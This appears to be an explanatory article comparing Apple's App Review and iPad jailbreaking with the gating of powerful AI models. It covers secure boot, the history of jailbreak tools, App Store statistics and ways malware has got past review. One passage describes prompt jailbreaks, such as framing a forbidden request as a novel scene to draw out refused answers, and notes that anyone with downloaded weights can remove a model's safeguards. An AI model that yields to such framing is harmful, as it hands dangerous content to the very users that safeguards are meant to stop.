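# App Store approval, iPad jailbreaking and the gating of AI models

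## What are app review, jailbreaking and gated access to AI?

The iPad is a tablet computer that Apple introduced in January 2010 and began selling in the United States on 3 April of that year. By default, it has always run only software that Apple has approved. Apple checks programs through a process called App Review and sells or gives away the approved ones in its App Store. Some owners have used flaws in the iPad's security to install other software, a practice known as jailbreaking. In 2026, AI companies and the United States government put similar restrictions on the strongest AI models. The companies limited some models to chosen customers, and the government asked to see new ones before their public release. Both fields now have gates, which are rules or mechanisms that allow some software, users or uses and refuse others.

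### A computer with one shop

Apple (2010) introduced the iPad as a device for the web, email, photographs, video, music, games and e-books, with prices starting at $499. It also announced an iPad version of iWork, its programs for documents, presentations and spreadsheets, which it called a "desktop-class productivity suite". The iPad was a general-purpose computer in the sense that new programs could give it new uses. It ran almost all of the more than 140,000 iPhone apps already in Apple's App Store, the only place ordinary owners could get apps. Apple (2010) reported that on the first day of sales it sold over 300,000 iPads in the US and their owners downloaded over one million apps.

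The owner of a Mac or Windows PC of the same year could buy a program on a disc, download one from a website or write one, and run it without the manufacturer's approval. Popular Science's *The iPad’s Closed System* (2010) pointed out that Mac owners could install any program, while iPad owners could install only what Apple allowed. It warned that Apple could now shut out programs it disliked or competed with, on a machine that people would use for work they had previously done on a computer.

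The iPad had an allowlist, the computer security term for a rule that permits only what is on a list. Antivirus software on a PC typically works from a blocklist, which forbids only what is on it. A program that nobody has examined yet can therefore run under a blocklist but not under an allowlist.

Opinion at the time split over how much Apple's control over iPad apps mattered. Princeton CITP's *iPad*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, compared the tablet to Disneyland, which is clean, safe and efficient because Disney approves every restaurant and shop in advance. On this view, such control also leads to blandness, because no central planner can keep up with the flow of new ideas, and a planner whom customers will blame for anything offensive becomes cautious. One commenter on the post objected only to the lack of other stores, which Apple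 could have allowed alongside its own. The technology writer John Gruber (2010) agreed that the iPad was closed compared with personal computers, but thought it remarkably open compared with many other computing devices. His example was a 13-year-old who had made a drawing app with a 14-year-old friend and was selling it in the App Store.

Apple reviews every new app, update and in-app purchase. According to its *App Review* page, it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours on average. The rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* fall under five headings: safety, performance, business, design and legal. Apple can reject an app because it would harm someone, but also because it crashes, copies another app or offers too little, so a rejection does not by itself show that the app was dangerous.

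Not all software on today's iPads comes through the App Store. Developers can install their own apps on a device with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, or share them with others through what Apple calls Ad Hoc distribution. Web apps open in the browser without App Review. In the European Union, developers can also offer iPad apps through other marketplaces or their own websites once the apps pass "notarization", for which Apple applies only some of its guidelines.

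Sideloading means installing an app from outside the device maker's store. Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021), which argues against sideloading, uses the word for both direct downloads and third-party stores. Where the maker permits sideloading, as on Android phones, users can do it without bypassing the device's software restrictions.

A device jailbreak uses a security flaw to make an iPad or iPhone run software that Apple has not signed. A signature is a cryptographic mark that the device checks for before it runs a program. The word "jailbreak" may come from the "jail" in which Unix systems confined a program to one part of the file system. Apple's *iPad User Guide* lists jailbreaking under "Unauthorized modification of iPadOS" and warns of malware, crashes, shorter battery life and an iPad that may stop working permanently after a later update. It adds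 that jailbreaking violates the software licence and that Apple may refuse to service the iPad.

### AI models and their weights

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that most AI models instead learn from data, and that what they learn is stored in their weights. Such a model is usually a neural network, a large web of simple, connected calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Developers train the model by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are saved in a file. Anyone with that file, enough computing power and ordinary software to run it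 can use the model, copy it or train it further.

A chatbot includes more than a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues call the whole product an AI system, and give content filters and a user interface as examples of what a developer may add around the model. Such filters are separate from the weights, so someone who obtains only the weights does not get the filters.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers type into a website or connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API), and only text passes between them and the provider. According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, this lets the provider monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut a user off or withdraw the model altogether.

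An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 2. The term is looser than "open source", which requires the developer to release other components too, though people disagree about which ones. Toh and Jain point out that once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all those powers over that copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other tools and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. Toh and Jain oppose releasing the most capable models this way, but they also say that open weights allow private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies.

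An iPad falls somewhere between a hosted model and downloaded weights. The owner has the whole machine, as with downloaded weights, but Apple's lock is built into it. The lock on a hosted model is on servers that the user has no physical access to. Downloaded weights come with neither kind of lock. Training may have taught the model to refuse certain requests, but a person who has the file doesn't need the developer's approval to run it.

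In writing about AI, "jailbreak" has a second meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean wording a prompt, the input a user submits, so that it gets past a system's safeguards and draws out something harmful, such as directions for making a weapon. In a prompt jailbreak of this kind, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, hoping the model will answer what it would otherwise refuse.

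Device jailbreaks and prompt jailbreaks have little in common beyond the name. A device jailbreak changes the operating system so that, while it lasts, the iPad will run programs from any source. A prompt jailbreak gets the user an answer or a series of answers without changing the model's weights. Apple can fix the flaw behind a device jailbreak in a later version of the system, but the iPad's owner can decline the update. The provider of a hosted model receives the full text of every prompt jailbreak, so it can study the trick, adjust the safeguards for everyone at once and close the user's account.

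### What a gate can check

A gate on software determines whether a program may be distributed at all, as App Review does for the iPad. The nearest equivalent for AI is government review before release. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before the public gets them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system, but a White House official quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

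A gate on users determines who can get the software. On the iPad, each app's developer answers questions about its content, and Apple uses the answers to give the app an age rating. Parental controls can then keep the app from a child, though the child's parents can still install it for themselves. In AI, the CNBC report says that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a handful of partners the company's Mythos model for cybersecurity. Schemes that give vetted users abilities withheld from the public are called trusted access. A government can also influence who gets a model. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI restricted a new model in June 2026 at the administration's request.

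Toh and Jain propose using this kind of gate more generally. They observe that the usual argument about "open" and "closed" AI conflates two separate decisions, how capable a system may become and who may obtain it. Under their proposal, anyone could access weak models for learning, even anonymously. More capable models would require registration and identity checks, and only vetted organisations could access the strongest systems, with every access recorded. A developer could not get around the scheme by calling a powerful model educational, because a model's stated purpose cannot lower the tier set by its abilities. They want regulatory bodies to run the tiers, and they do not claim that tiers would end misuse.

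A gate on uses applies while somebody is using the software. An iPad app needs permission to use the camera, the microphone or the owner's location, and the owner can refuse the camera even to an app that has passed App Review. The provider of a hosted AI model can refuse a single request, or cut off a user who shows a pattern of abuse. Providers have to handle much of the difficulty with AI at this gate, because the same model can help a security engineer find a flaw to fix it and help a thief find it to break in. A check on the model cannot separate those two people, and a check on identity will also fail to separate them if the thief has a respectable employer.

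The people running these gates also have different information. A reviewer who examines an app or a model before release has to predict how people will use it. A provider that monitors use can see what people actually do, but only while the software runs somewhere the provider can observe. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives up both its gate on users and its gate on uses, leaving only whatever review took place before release.

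People get around each gate in a different way. A device jailbreak bypasses the gate on software, and a prompt jailbreak bypasses the gate on uses. The obvious way around a gate on users is a false identity or someone else's account.

### Prevented, or moved?

Apple argued in 2021 that if it had to permit other app stores, "malicious apps would simply migrate to third-party stores" and go on infecting devices. Apple meant this as a reason to keep a single store, but it was also admitting that rejection alone does not stop malware authors, and that app review works because they have no other way to distribute their apps. By contrast, someone refused by a hosted AI model can often try a competitor's model or download an open-weight one.

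Criminologists use the term displacement for the movement of blocked activity to another channel, place or method. Because of displacement, a gate may prevent fewer harms than the number of people it refuses. Suppose a gate turns away 100 people who each intend some harm. If 60 give up and 30 of the other 40 succeed elsewhere, the gate has prevented 70 harms. A gatekeeper who counts refusals will report 100, and a critic who cites the 30 as proof that gates are useless will be wrong too. The 30 may also have moved to a channel that nobody monitors, where they are harder to catch.

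A related idea in AI policy is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withholding a model can prevent only this added risk, so it has little benefit when an equally capable model is already free to download. It may prevent a great deal of harm if the model can do something no other can, at least until a competitor catches up.

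Gates also push people with harmless purposes to other routes. An iPad owner who wants a program that Apple rejected for its design may jailbreak the device to get it, which Apple says removes layers of protection against malware. A gate can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, and any estimate of its benefit has to subtract that harm.

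## How does an iPad refuse unapproved software, and how was that lock broken?

An iPad checks software at every stage from power-on to the opening of an app. Each stage verifies the next before handing over control, so in principle no program runs without Apple's approval. Jailbreakers look for a mistake in one of these checks. The stage where they find it determines what they can do with the device and whether Apple can fix the mistake.

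### From the chip to the app

The checks rely on digital signatures. Apple uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature for software it approves. The iPad holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The signature covers a hash of the software, a short number computed from its full contents. If anyone changes even one character of the program, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The iPad can therefore check that Apple approved a program and that nobody has altered it since.

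When an iPad starts, its processor first runs code from a read-only memory called the Boot ROM. Nothing checks this code, because nothing runs before it. Apple says the code and Apple's public key are built into the chip during manufacture and cannot be changed afterwards. The Boot ROM checks the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of iPadOS, which controls the memory, the files and every other program. Devices with an A9 chip or older have one more loader between the Boot ROM and iBoot. Apple calls the whole sequence the secure boot chain.

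Once the kernel is running, it checks every program that tries to start. *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025* (Fröder, 2025) describes three kinds of software the kernel accepts. Lars Fröder is a German security researcher who wrote Dopamine, the main jailbreak for recent devices.

- Apple's own system programs have no individual signatures. iPadOS comes with a list of their hashes, called a trust cache, and the kernel looks each program up in it.
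- App Store apps have a signature that Apple adds when the developer submits them.
- Apps that developers install directly have a signature made with a certificate that Apple issued to the developer. They run only if the owner has switched on a setting called developer mode, and their permissions are very limited.

The iPad's kernel blocks unapproved software from starting. In a slide on the purpose of code signing, Fröder writes that Apple uses it to keep control over all authorised software, and adds an emoji with dollar signs for eyes, apparently to suggest a financial motive.

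A valid signature proves only that somebody with the right key approved the program. The kernel will still run a malicious app that gets through App Review, or an app that a company signs by misusing its certificate for distributing apps to its own staff. The next protection is the sandbox, which limits what an installed app can read or do. Every app has a list of permissions, called entitlements, that determine which files it can open, which hardware drivers it can use and whether the sandbox applies to it. Fröder gives the example of the chat app Discord, whose entitlements let it use the camera while other apps are on the screen and open links to Discord's own web addresses.

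The signature also covers the app's entitlements, so a developer who added a permission after approval would invalidate the signature. A jailbreak therefore weakens Apple's control over what apps may do as well as which apps exist, because a program that can run without a genuine signature can also have whatever permissions its author wrote into it.

### Where the lock can fail

An attacker who uses a flaw in the Boot ROM to skip the chip's first check can load an altered iBoot and kernel. The later checks won't catch the change because the altered software performs them. The known attacks of this kind require physical access to the device and a cable to a computer. Because the Boot ROM cannot be rewritten, the attack lasts only until the device restarts, and Apple cannot fix the flaw with an update.

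A jailbreak that uses a kernel flaw runs after the iPad has started normally with genuine Apple software. A program exploits the flaw to read or change memory that should be off limits, and can then disable the signature check or get round it. Apple can fix a kernel flaw in the next version of iPadOS.

Browsers are exposed in a different way, because they routinely process pages written by strangers. A flaw in the browser can let a web page run its own code on the iPad without the owner installing anything. The browser has its own sandbox, so a jailbreak that starts there usually needs a kernel flaw as well, but it needs no cable and works from any distance.

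Sometimes the flaw is in the signature check itself. In 2023 Apple fixed a bug in the component that checks App Store signatures. If a program had two signatures, the component confirmed that the last was genuine but then relied on what the first one covered. A program Apple had never seen could therefore pass the check by carrying a genuine Apple signature copied from a store app. Fröder used this bug in TrollStore, a tool that installed unapproved apps permanently. TrollStore was not a jailbreak, because it did not alter the kernel and could not modify other apps.

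Jailbreakers also classify their tools by what happens at a restart:

- An untethered jailbreak survives it.
- With a semi-untethered one, the iPad comes back locked and the owner opens an app to unlock it again.
- A semi-tethered one needs a computer for that step.
- With a fully tethered one, the iPad won't start at all without the computer.

### From JailbreakMe to palera1n

In May 2010, about a month after the iPad went on sale, a programmer named Nicholas Allegra, known as comex, released Spirit, the first iPad jailbreak, which also worked on iPhones. His better-known tool, JailbreakMe, was a website. Version 3.0, released in July 2011, worked on the first iPad and was the first jailbreak for the iPad 2. The owner opened the page in Safari, Apple's browser, and the site used a flaw there to jailbreak the iPad without a computer or cable. The iPad stayed jailbroken after a restart.

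Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that criminals could use the same weakness to steal information or install malware. The warning was fair, because JailbreakMe 3.0 removed an iPad's restrictions through a website, and a malicious site could do the same without the owner's consent. Apple closed the hole on 15 July, ten days after JailbreakMe 3.0 came out. The public jailbreak prompted this quick fix, which would not have happened if the person who found the hole had kept it secret.

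Most jailbreaks of the period installed Cydia, a program for finding, installing and updating other software. It served as a rival to the App Store, and anyone could add a source of software to it without following Apple's guidelines. It had become the main installer for jailbroken iPhones in 2008, before the iPad existed. Most of what it offered was "tweaks", small additions that changed how iPadOS or another app behaved, rather than standalone apps. Apple's store could not have offered tweaks even with looser rules, because the sandbox stops one app from changing another.

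In February 2013, four hackers calling themselves the evad3rs released evasi0n. Owners ran it from a Windows, Mac or Linux computer, and it gave an untethered jailbreak to iPads from the iPad 2 to the fourth generation, the first iPad mini and several iPhones. So many people tried to download it at first that the site returned errors. Apple fixed the flaws it exploited in iOS 6.1.3.

The contest continued at that pace for several years. A Chinese team called Pangu released a jailbreak for iOS 9 on 14 October 2015, and Apple disabled it with an update seven days later. In 2020 a tool called unc0ver launched with support for every device that could run the latest system. According to Vice, no jailbreak had done that since iOS 10. Its developer, who goes by Pwn20wnd, told Vice that iPhones were getting more secure each year because Apple learned from public jailbreaks and from attacks it found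 in use. Apple often credited jailbreakers in its release notes for finding security holes, and it hired at least two of them, one only temporarily.

In September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a Boot ROM flaw that a software update cannot fix. It affects chips from the A5 to the A11, and The Verge put the number of vulnerable iPhones in the hundreds of millions. The previous public Boot ROM exploit dated from 2010. The security company Trail of Bits noted in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* that Apple had fixed the flaw in the A12 but was still selling some iPhones, iPads and iPods with older chips. To fix those models, Apple would have had to manufacture new versions of the chips. Trail of Bits thought this unlikely, since Apple had not done so for the iPhone 4 after the 2010 exploit.

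checkm8 was the first step of a jailbreak, and others had to build the rest. It did not give a thief everything on the device either. Apple's chips have a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, which manages the keys to the owner's data and slows down attempts to guess the passcode. Trail of Bits could not yet tell how far checkm8 weakened that protection, but expected an attacker to need the passcode anyway, and advised people at risk to choose a long one or buy a newer phone. Schneier, in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, quotes the view that security researchers studying their own phones would benefit most, and that ordinary users would face too many further hurdles.

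Developers soon removed some of those hurdles. The checkra1n tool turned the flaw into a jailbreak in November 2019, and palera1n extended it to later systems from 2022. palera1n is semi-tethered, so the owner has to reconnect the device to a computer after every restart. The seventh-generation iPad, which came out in the same month as checkm8, has an A10 chip. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide*, updated in August 2026, lists palera1n as working on that iPad up to iPadOS 18.7.2. Apple had released iPadOS 18.7.11 by late October. The flaw is permanent, but palera1n can lag behind Apple's releases because its developers have to adapt it to each new system.

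### Legal on phones first

In the United States, the main legal obstacle for owners was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including the software on an iPad. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, and each lasts three years.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for an exemption for jailbreaking. Apple opposed it, arguing that jailbreaking infringed its copyright. On 26 July 2010 the Library of Congress granted the exemption for phones, so that owners could run lawfully obtained programs that Apple had not approved. The exemption did not cover the iPad, which had been on sale for less than four months.

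In October 2012 the Copyright Office again supported the exemption for phones but refused to extend it to tablets. It considered the category "tablet" too broad and ill-defined, and worried about unintended effects on other devices. This was odd, because the iPhone and the iPad ran largely the same system behind the same lock. When evasi0n appeared about three months later, the exemption covered using it on an iPhone 5 but not on an iPad mini.

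The 2015 rulemaking ended the difference by extending the exemption to all-purpose mobile computing devices, including tablets. Later rulemakings have renewed the exemption, most recently in October 2024, and the next decision is due in 2027.

The exemption protects a person who jailbreaks a device. It is less clear whether it also protects people who distribute jailbreaking tools, though hardly any owners could jailbreak an iPad without them. Apple has generally not threatened jailbreak developers with legal action. The exemption doesn't require Apple to make iPads that owners can unlock, and Apple can still repair the flaws that jailbreaks use and refuse service.

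### Why jailbreaks became rare

The technical barriers to jailbreaking rose the most. On early iPads, a jailbreaker who could write to the kernel's memory could overwrite the signature check. Later chips make the kernel's code read-only in hardware. They also attach short cryptographic codes to some memory addresses so the system can detect tampering, and they shield a few sensitive areas of memory from the rest of the kernel. Apple describes such features as a way to frustrate common attacks even after an attacker's code is running.

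Dopamine, which Fröder first released in 2023, shows how jailbreaks had to adapt. It adds the hashes of unapproved programs to a trust cache, so the kernel accepts those programs under its ordinary rules, without any change to its code. The cache is in one of the shielded areas, so Dopamine needs one flaw to reach the kernel's memory and another to get past the shield. To get past the shield, it has used a flaw that attackers had already exploited in Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones that became public in 2023.

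In his 2025 talk, Fröder called public kernel exploitation "as good as dead" and wrote "Eta never?" for a jailbreak of iOS 17 or 18. Apple had eliminated a whole class of kernel flaws in version 17.3 and had also introduced a stronger protection, the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM). Researchers had stopped publishing usable flaws.

He released one himself, Dopamine 3.0, in August 2026. It was the first jailbreak for iOS 26 and came 326 days after that system's release, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). Even so, the talk was largely right about newer devices. On iOS 26, the tool works only with A12 and A13 chips, and only on the first two versions, 26.0 and 26.0.1. According to Fröder's release notes, published as opa334 in *Dopamine 3.0*, the tool runs on simulated devices that have SPTM with systems as recent as the test versions of iOS 27.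 On real devices with SPTM, it stops at 17.3.1 because nobody has published a way past SPTM in later versions. This is unusually direct evidence that one hardware-backed protection, not a lack of effort, keeps those devices closed.

Apple also prevents owners from going back to older software. Reinstalling a version of the system requires fresh approval from Apple's servers, and Apple stops approving old versions soon after it replaces them. An owner who updates an iPad therefore usually cannot return to a version that a jailbreak supports. Owners who want to keep that option must put off updates, which leaves their devices with security holes that Apple has already described in public. Owners of jailbroken devices often face the same choice, which accounts for some of the malware risk.

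Money also discourages people from publishing jailbreaks. Companies that sell hacking tools to governments pay for unknown flaws in Apple's systems, and a flaw loses most of its value once Apple learns of it and repairs it. A person who finds one can sell it, report it to Apple or publish it in a free jailbreak, which earns little or nothing. Better protection means the finder gives up more by publishing, because an attack now needs several flaws in combination and each is harder to find.

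Meanwhile, owners had fewer reasons to jailbreak because Apple was adding features that had previously required tweaks. Tweaks offered quick access to settings years before Apple added Control Center in iOS 7. Apple added support for third-party keyboards in iOS 8, a file manager in iOS 11 and dark mode in iOS 13. In 2025, iPadOS 26 added windows that owners could move and resize, which a tweak called MilkyWay had offered on much older systems. These similarities do not prove that Apple copied any particular tweak.

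Official ways to install other software also multiplied. Since 2015, anyone with Xcode and a free account has been able to put their own app on an iPad, although it stops working after seven days unless reinstalled. Bada (2026) responded to Dopamine 3.0 in *La renaissance du jailbreak* by asking who still needed it now that EU rules had partly opened the iPhone. A reader asked much the same thing in the most popular comment under the MacRumors report.

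Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed, and they reinforce one another. For example, volunteers are less likely to spend a year on a jailbreak that few people want. But the release notes suggest that the hardware protections now matter most for recent iPads, since Fröder was willing to do the work and had the rest of the tool ready.

### The lock in late 2026

iClarified's guide gives the newest system that owners can jailbreak on each iPad. These are some of its entries from August 2026:

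| iPad | Chip | Newest version with a public jailbreak | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Air 2 | A8X | iPadOS 15.8.8 | Dopamine or palera1n |
| iPad, 6th generation | A10 | iPadOS 17.7.11 | Dopamine or palera1n |
| iPad, 7th generation | A10 | iPadOS 18.7.2 | palera1n |
| iPad, 8th generation | A12 | iPadOS 26.0.1 | Dopamine |
| iPad, 9th generation | A13 | iPadOS 26.0.1 | Dopamine |
| iPad, 10th generation | A14 | iPadOS 17.3.1 | Dopamine |
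| iPad Pro 11-inch, 4th generation | M2 | iPadOS 17.3.1 | Dopamine |

The tenth-generation iPad is newer than the ninth, but a jailbreak works on it only if it still runs software from early 2024. Few owners will have gone that long without updating. The guide lists no jailbreak for any iPad with an M3 chip or later.

The A12 and A13 chips also have a permanent flaw, which will leave every device that uses them vulnerable for as long as it works, according to *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026). In June 2026 a Barcelona company called Paradigm Shift published a Boot ROM exploit for the flaw, named usbliter8. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026) reports that the company sells hacking tools to government agencies. The A14 and later chips are immune because they correctly set up DART, a component that restricts the memory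 connected hardware can reach, according to Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026). The exploit does not directly break into the Secure Enclave. By August nobody had turned usbliter8 into a jailbreak, and Dopamine 3.0 relies on other flaws. A jailbreak based on usbliter8 could do for the eighth- and ninth-generation iPads what checkm8 did for the seventh.

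The newest devices can still be jailbroken. 凤凰网's *运行iOS 27.1的苹果首款折叠iPhone Duo被越狱* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two demonstrations by the security company Calif. On 16 October, at a conference in Paris, Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. A week later, on the day Apple's folding iPhone Duo went on sale, it released a video of a jailbroken one whose app icons slid around the screen as the phone tilted. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* calls the Paris jailbreak the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart, and says the attack can begin with a PDF sent through a messaging app.

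iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the researchers had bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a recent Apple protection against spyware, and that Apple responded with an update. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which the jailbreak persisted after an update to iOS 27.2 and with Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who fear targeted attacks, turned on. All of these demonstrations used iPhones, so they don't establish that the method works on an iPad.

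Ordinary owners can't use any of this. The security researcher Stefan Esser told the German site Heise that he would not release a tool for end users for now, though perhaps a proof of concept. In 2011 Allegra made a comparable ability available on a public website, where anyone with an iPad 2 could use it that afternoon. Since then, the main change has been in who gets the flaws. Apple's lock now stops nearly all owners of new devices, but a well-funded team can still break it and has more reason than the hobbyists had to keep its method private. The small number of public jailbreaks therefore makes the devices look more secure than they are.

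AI may make such flaws easier to find. In May 2026 Calif described an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and MIE switched on. One of its researchers found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working attack by 1 May. Mythos Preview, a version of the model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, helped to find the bugs and develop the attack. The team were specialists attacking a Mac, so the case does not show that a novice could do the same, or that it could be done on an iPad. But Fröder was pessimistic in 2025 partly because of the lack of new public exploits, and a model that helps to find bugs could change that if the people using it publish their findings.

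Older iPads will remain possible to jailbreak whatever happens to new ones. Apple still repairs their software. In March 2026 it released an update for devices that cannot go beyond version 15, to close holes that a criminal hacking kit was using. The update also stopped the Dopamine jailbreak on those devices for a while, but by August the iClarified guide listed it as working again on the next version. An update can repair the kernel, but it can't add hardware protections that an old chip lacks or rewrite a Boot ROM. Anyone who built a lock into AI chips would face the same problem, since a mistake in the permanent part would last until the owners replaced the hardware.

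## What does App Review check, and what gets past it?

App Review checks whether an app works, matches its description and follows Apple's rules at the time of review. It stops a lot of broken and fraudulent software, but it is much less effective against developers who hide what an app is for. AI features have made hiding an app's purpose easier, because the model that produces the app's pictures or text often runs on a server that Apple does not examine.

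### From upload to removal

When a new developer wants to sell an iPad app, Apple first checks the developer. According to its *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025), which EU law required, the company verifies the developer's identity, compares the name with government sanctions lists and looks for links to accounts it has closed.

The developer then uploads the app with a description, screenshots, a privacy policy and the answers that determine its age rating. Apple's software first analyses the code without running it and examines the images and text, then installs the app on a device, opens it and explores it. The software looks for web addresses that Apple has already linked to harm, similarities to known malicious apps, and code that could change the app's features after approval.

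Next, a human reviewer uses the app, with access to the software's findings. People are better than software at judging whether an app's behaviour makes sense. Apple's example is a calculator that asks for access to photos or the microphone, which a reviewer will probably find suspicious. A photo editor has an obvious reason to ask for photos, so the reviewer learns little from that request. The reviewer also considers whether the age rating fits and, if users can post content, whether the developer has a way to moderate it.

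Difficult cases go to specialists. Apple's *Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2023) describes one team that investigates how an app works and another that interprets the rules for new kinds of app. A board of senior executives makes the final decision.

If the reviewer rejects the photo editor, Apple tells the developer which guideline it broke. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. If the reviewer approves it, the app goes on sale with the signature that iPads require. Every update also goes through review. Between updates, Apple scans published apps from time to time and receives complaints from users. It may give a developer 14 to 30 days to deal with objectionable content, but it can remove a fraudulent app immediately. Since June 2026, Apple has also been able to remove apps whose developers have no plan for dealing with content violations,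 according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, the latest year reported, and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had at first rejected. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) splits the rejections into over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates.

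Most rejections had little to do with danger. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke a rule in the performance section of the guidelines, which covers matters such as crashes and inaccurate descriptions, and only about 7% broke one in the safety section. A submission can break several rules at once, so these groups can overlap. The 7% is somewhat too low as a measure of harmful apps, because Apple's privacy rules are in the legal section and some of its rules against deception are in the performance section.

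Apple removed 166,899 of the roughly 2.2 million apps already in the store. It cited fraud for 90,608 of these removals and design for 72,271, mostly of outdated apps. It removed 360 under its rule on sexual and pornographic content. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423 times. Apple says few appeals succeeded because most of the apps involved were illegal or fraudulent.

These figures measure how much App Review does, but they can't be used to work out what share of harmful apps it catches, because nobody has counted the ones it missed.

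### How long does a reviewer have?

Apple wrote in both 2023 and 2025 that over 500 people review apps. Submissions have grown a lot since then. In October 2026 Apple told a trade site that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). That is 2,250 an hour around the clock.

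Dividing reviewers' total hours by the number of submissions gives a rough idea of how long a person can spend on each one. The table assumes 500 reviewers who each spend 40 hours a week reviewing.

| Period | Submissions per week | Per reviewer per week | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 117,000 | 235 | 10 |
| 2024 | 149,000 | 299 | 8 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 350 | 7 |
| Autumn 2026 | 378,000 | 756 | 3 |

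The last row is the least certain, because Apple may have hired more reviewers since 2025 and says it has expanded its use of automation. But even if software alone had rejected 23% of the submissions in autumn 2026 and people had looked only at the rest, reviewers would have had about four minutes for each. To return to the ten minutes of 2022, Apple would need roughly 1,600 reviewers. These times are also averages, and a reviewer can clear a small bug fix quickly and spend the time saved on a new app.

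Several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that App Store approvals, which they expected within 24 to 48 hours, were taking several weeks in some cases. One had waited over a week for Apple to approve five apps that Google had approved within a day. Another complained that rejections seemed automated and were based on mistakes, and that reviewers overlooked the test accounts it had supplied. The site attributed the slowdown to apps made with AI tools, citing an earlier report in The Information that submissions had risen 84% in a year.

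Apple replied that reviews took 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates. It said it was prioritizing updates to existing apps and that some new apps took longer because they needed more scrutiny. The two accounts are compatible. If 90% of reviews still took less than 24 hours, as Apple promises on its website, the slowest tenth must have averaged at least six days for the overall average to be 1.5. The studios had mostly been submitting new games, which were more likely to be in that slow tenth.

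### Four ways in

Attackers have put harmful software on Apple's devices with the company's authorisation in at least four ways, and some of them would have worked even if reviewers had had more time.

A developer can build an app whose harmful behaviour does not exist until after approval. Tielei Wang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated this in 2013 with what they called a Jekyll app. They deliberately left memory errors in the app and scattered innocent-looking pieces of code through it, and Apple approved it. They then installed it on their own devices and sent it data that triggered the errors, which made the pieces run in an order that no reviewer had seen. The app could then post tweets, take photos and send emails and text messages without the user's knowledge. Apple's signature check did not prevent this, because Apple had signed every instruction and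 only the order had changed. A reviewer would have had to spot the errors and guess their purpose, which is difficult because ordinary apps contain many accidental errors.

Developers can submit malicious apps without knowing it. In 2015 someone altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and posted them on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers in China used these copies because downloads from Apple's own servers were slow. The altered version, which became known as XcodeGhost, added hidden code to every app it built, and this code sent information about the user's device to the attacker's server. Infected apps got through App Review, including a version of WeChat, China's main messaging app. Checking developers' identities didn't help, because the developers were not impostors. Apple removed the infected apps it found, and developers rebuilt them with genuine copies of Xcode.

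Companies can use certificates to install apps on their own staff's devices without going through App Review. In January 2019 TechCrunch reported that Facebook was using one to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. Facebook paid the app's users, some of them teenagers, for access to almost everything their phones sent over the internet. Apple had not reviewed the app, but after the report it revoked the certificate, which disabled both the app and the internal apps that Facebook's staff relied on.

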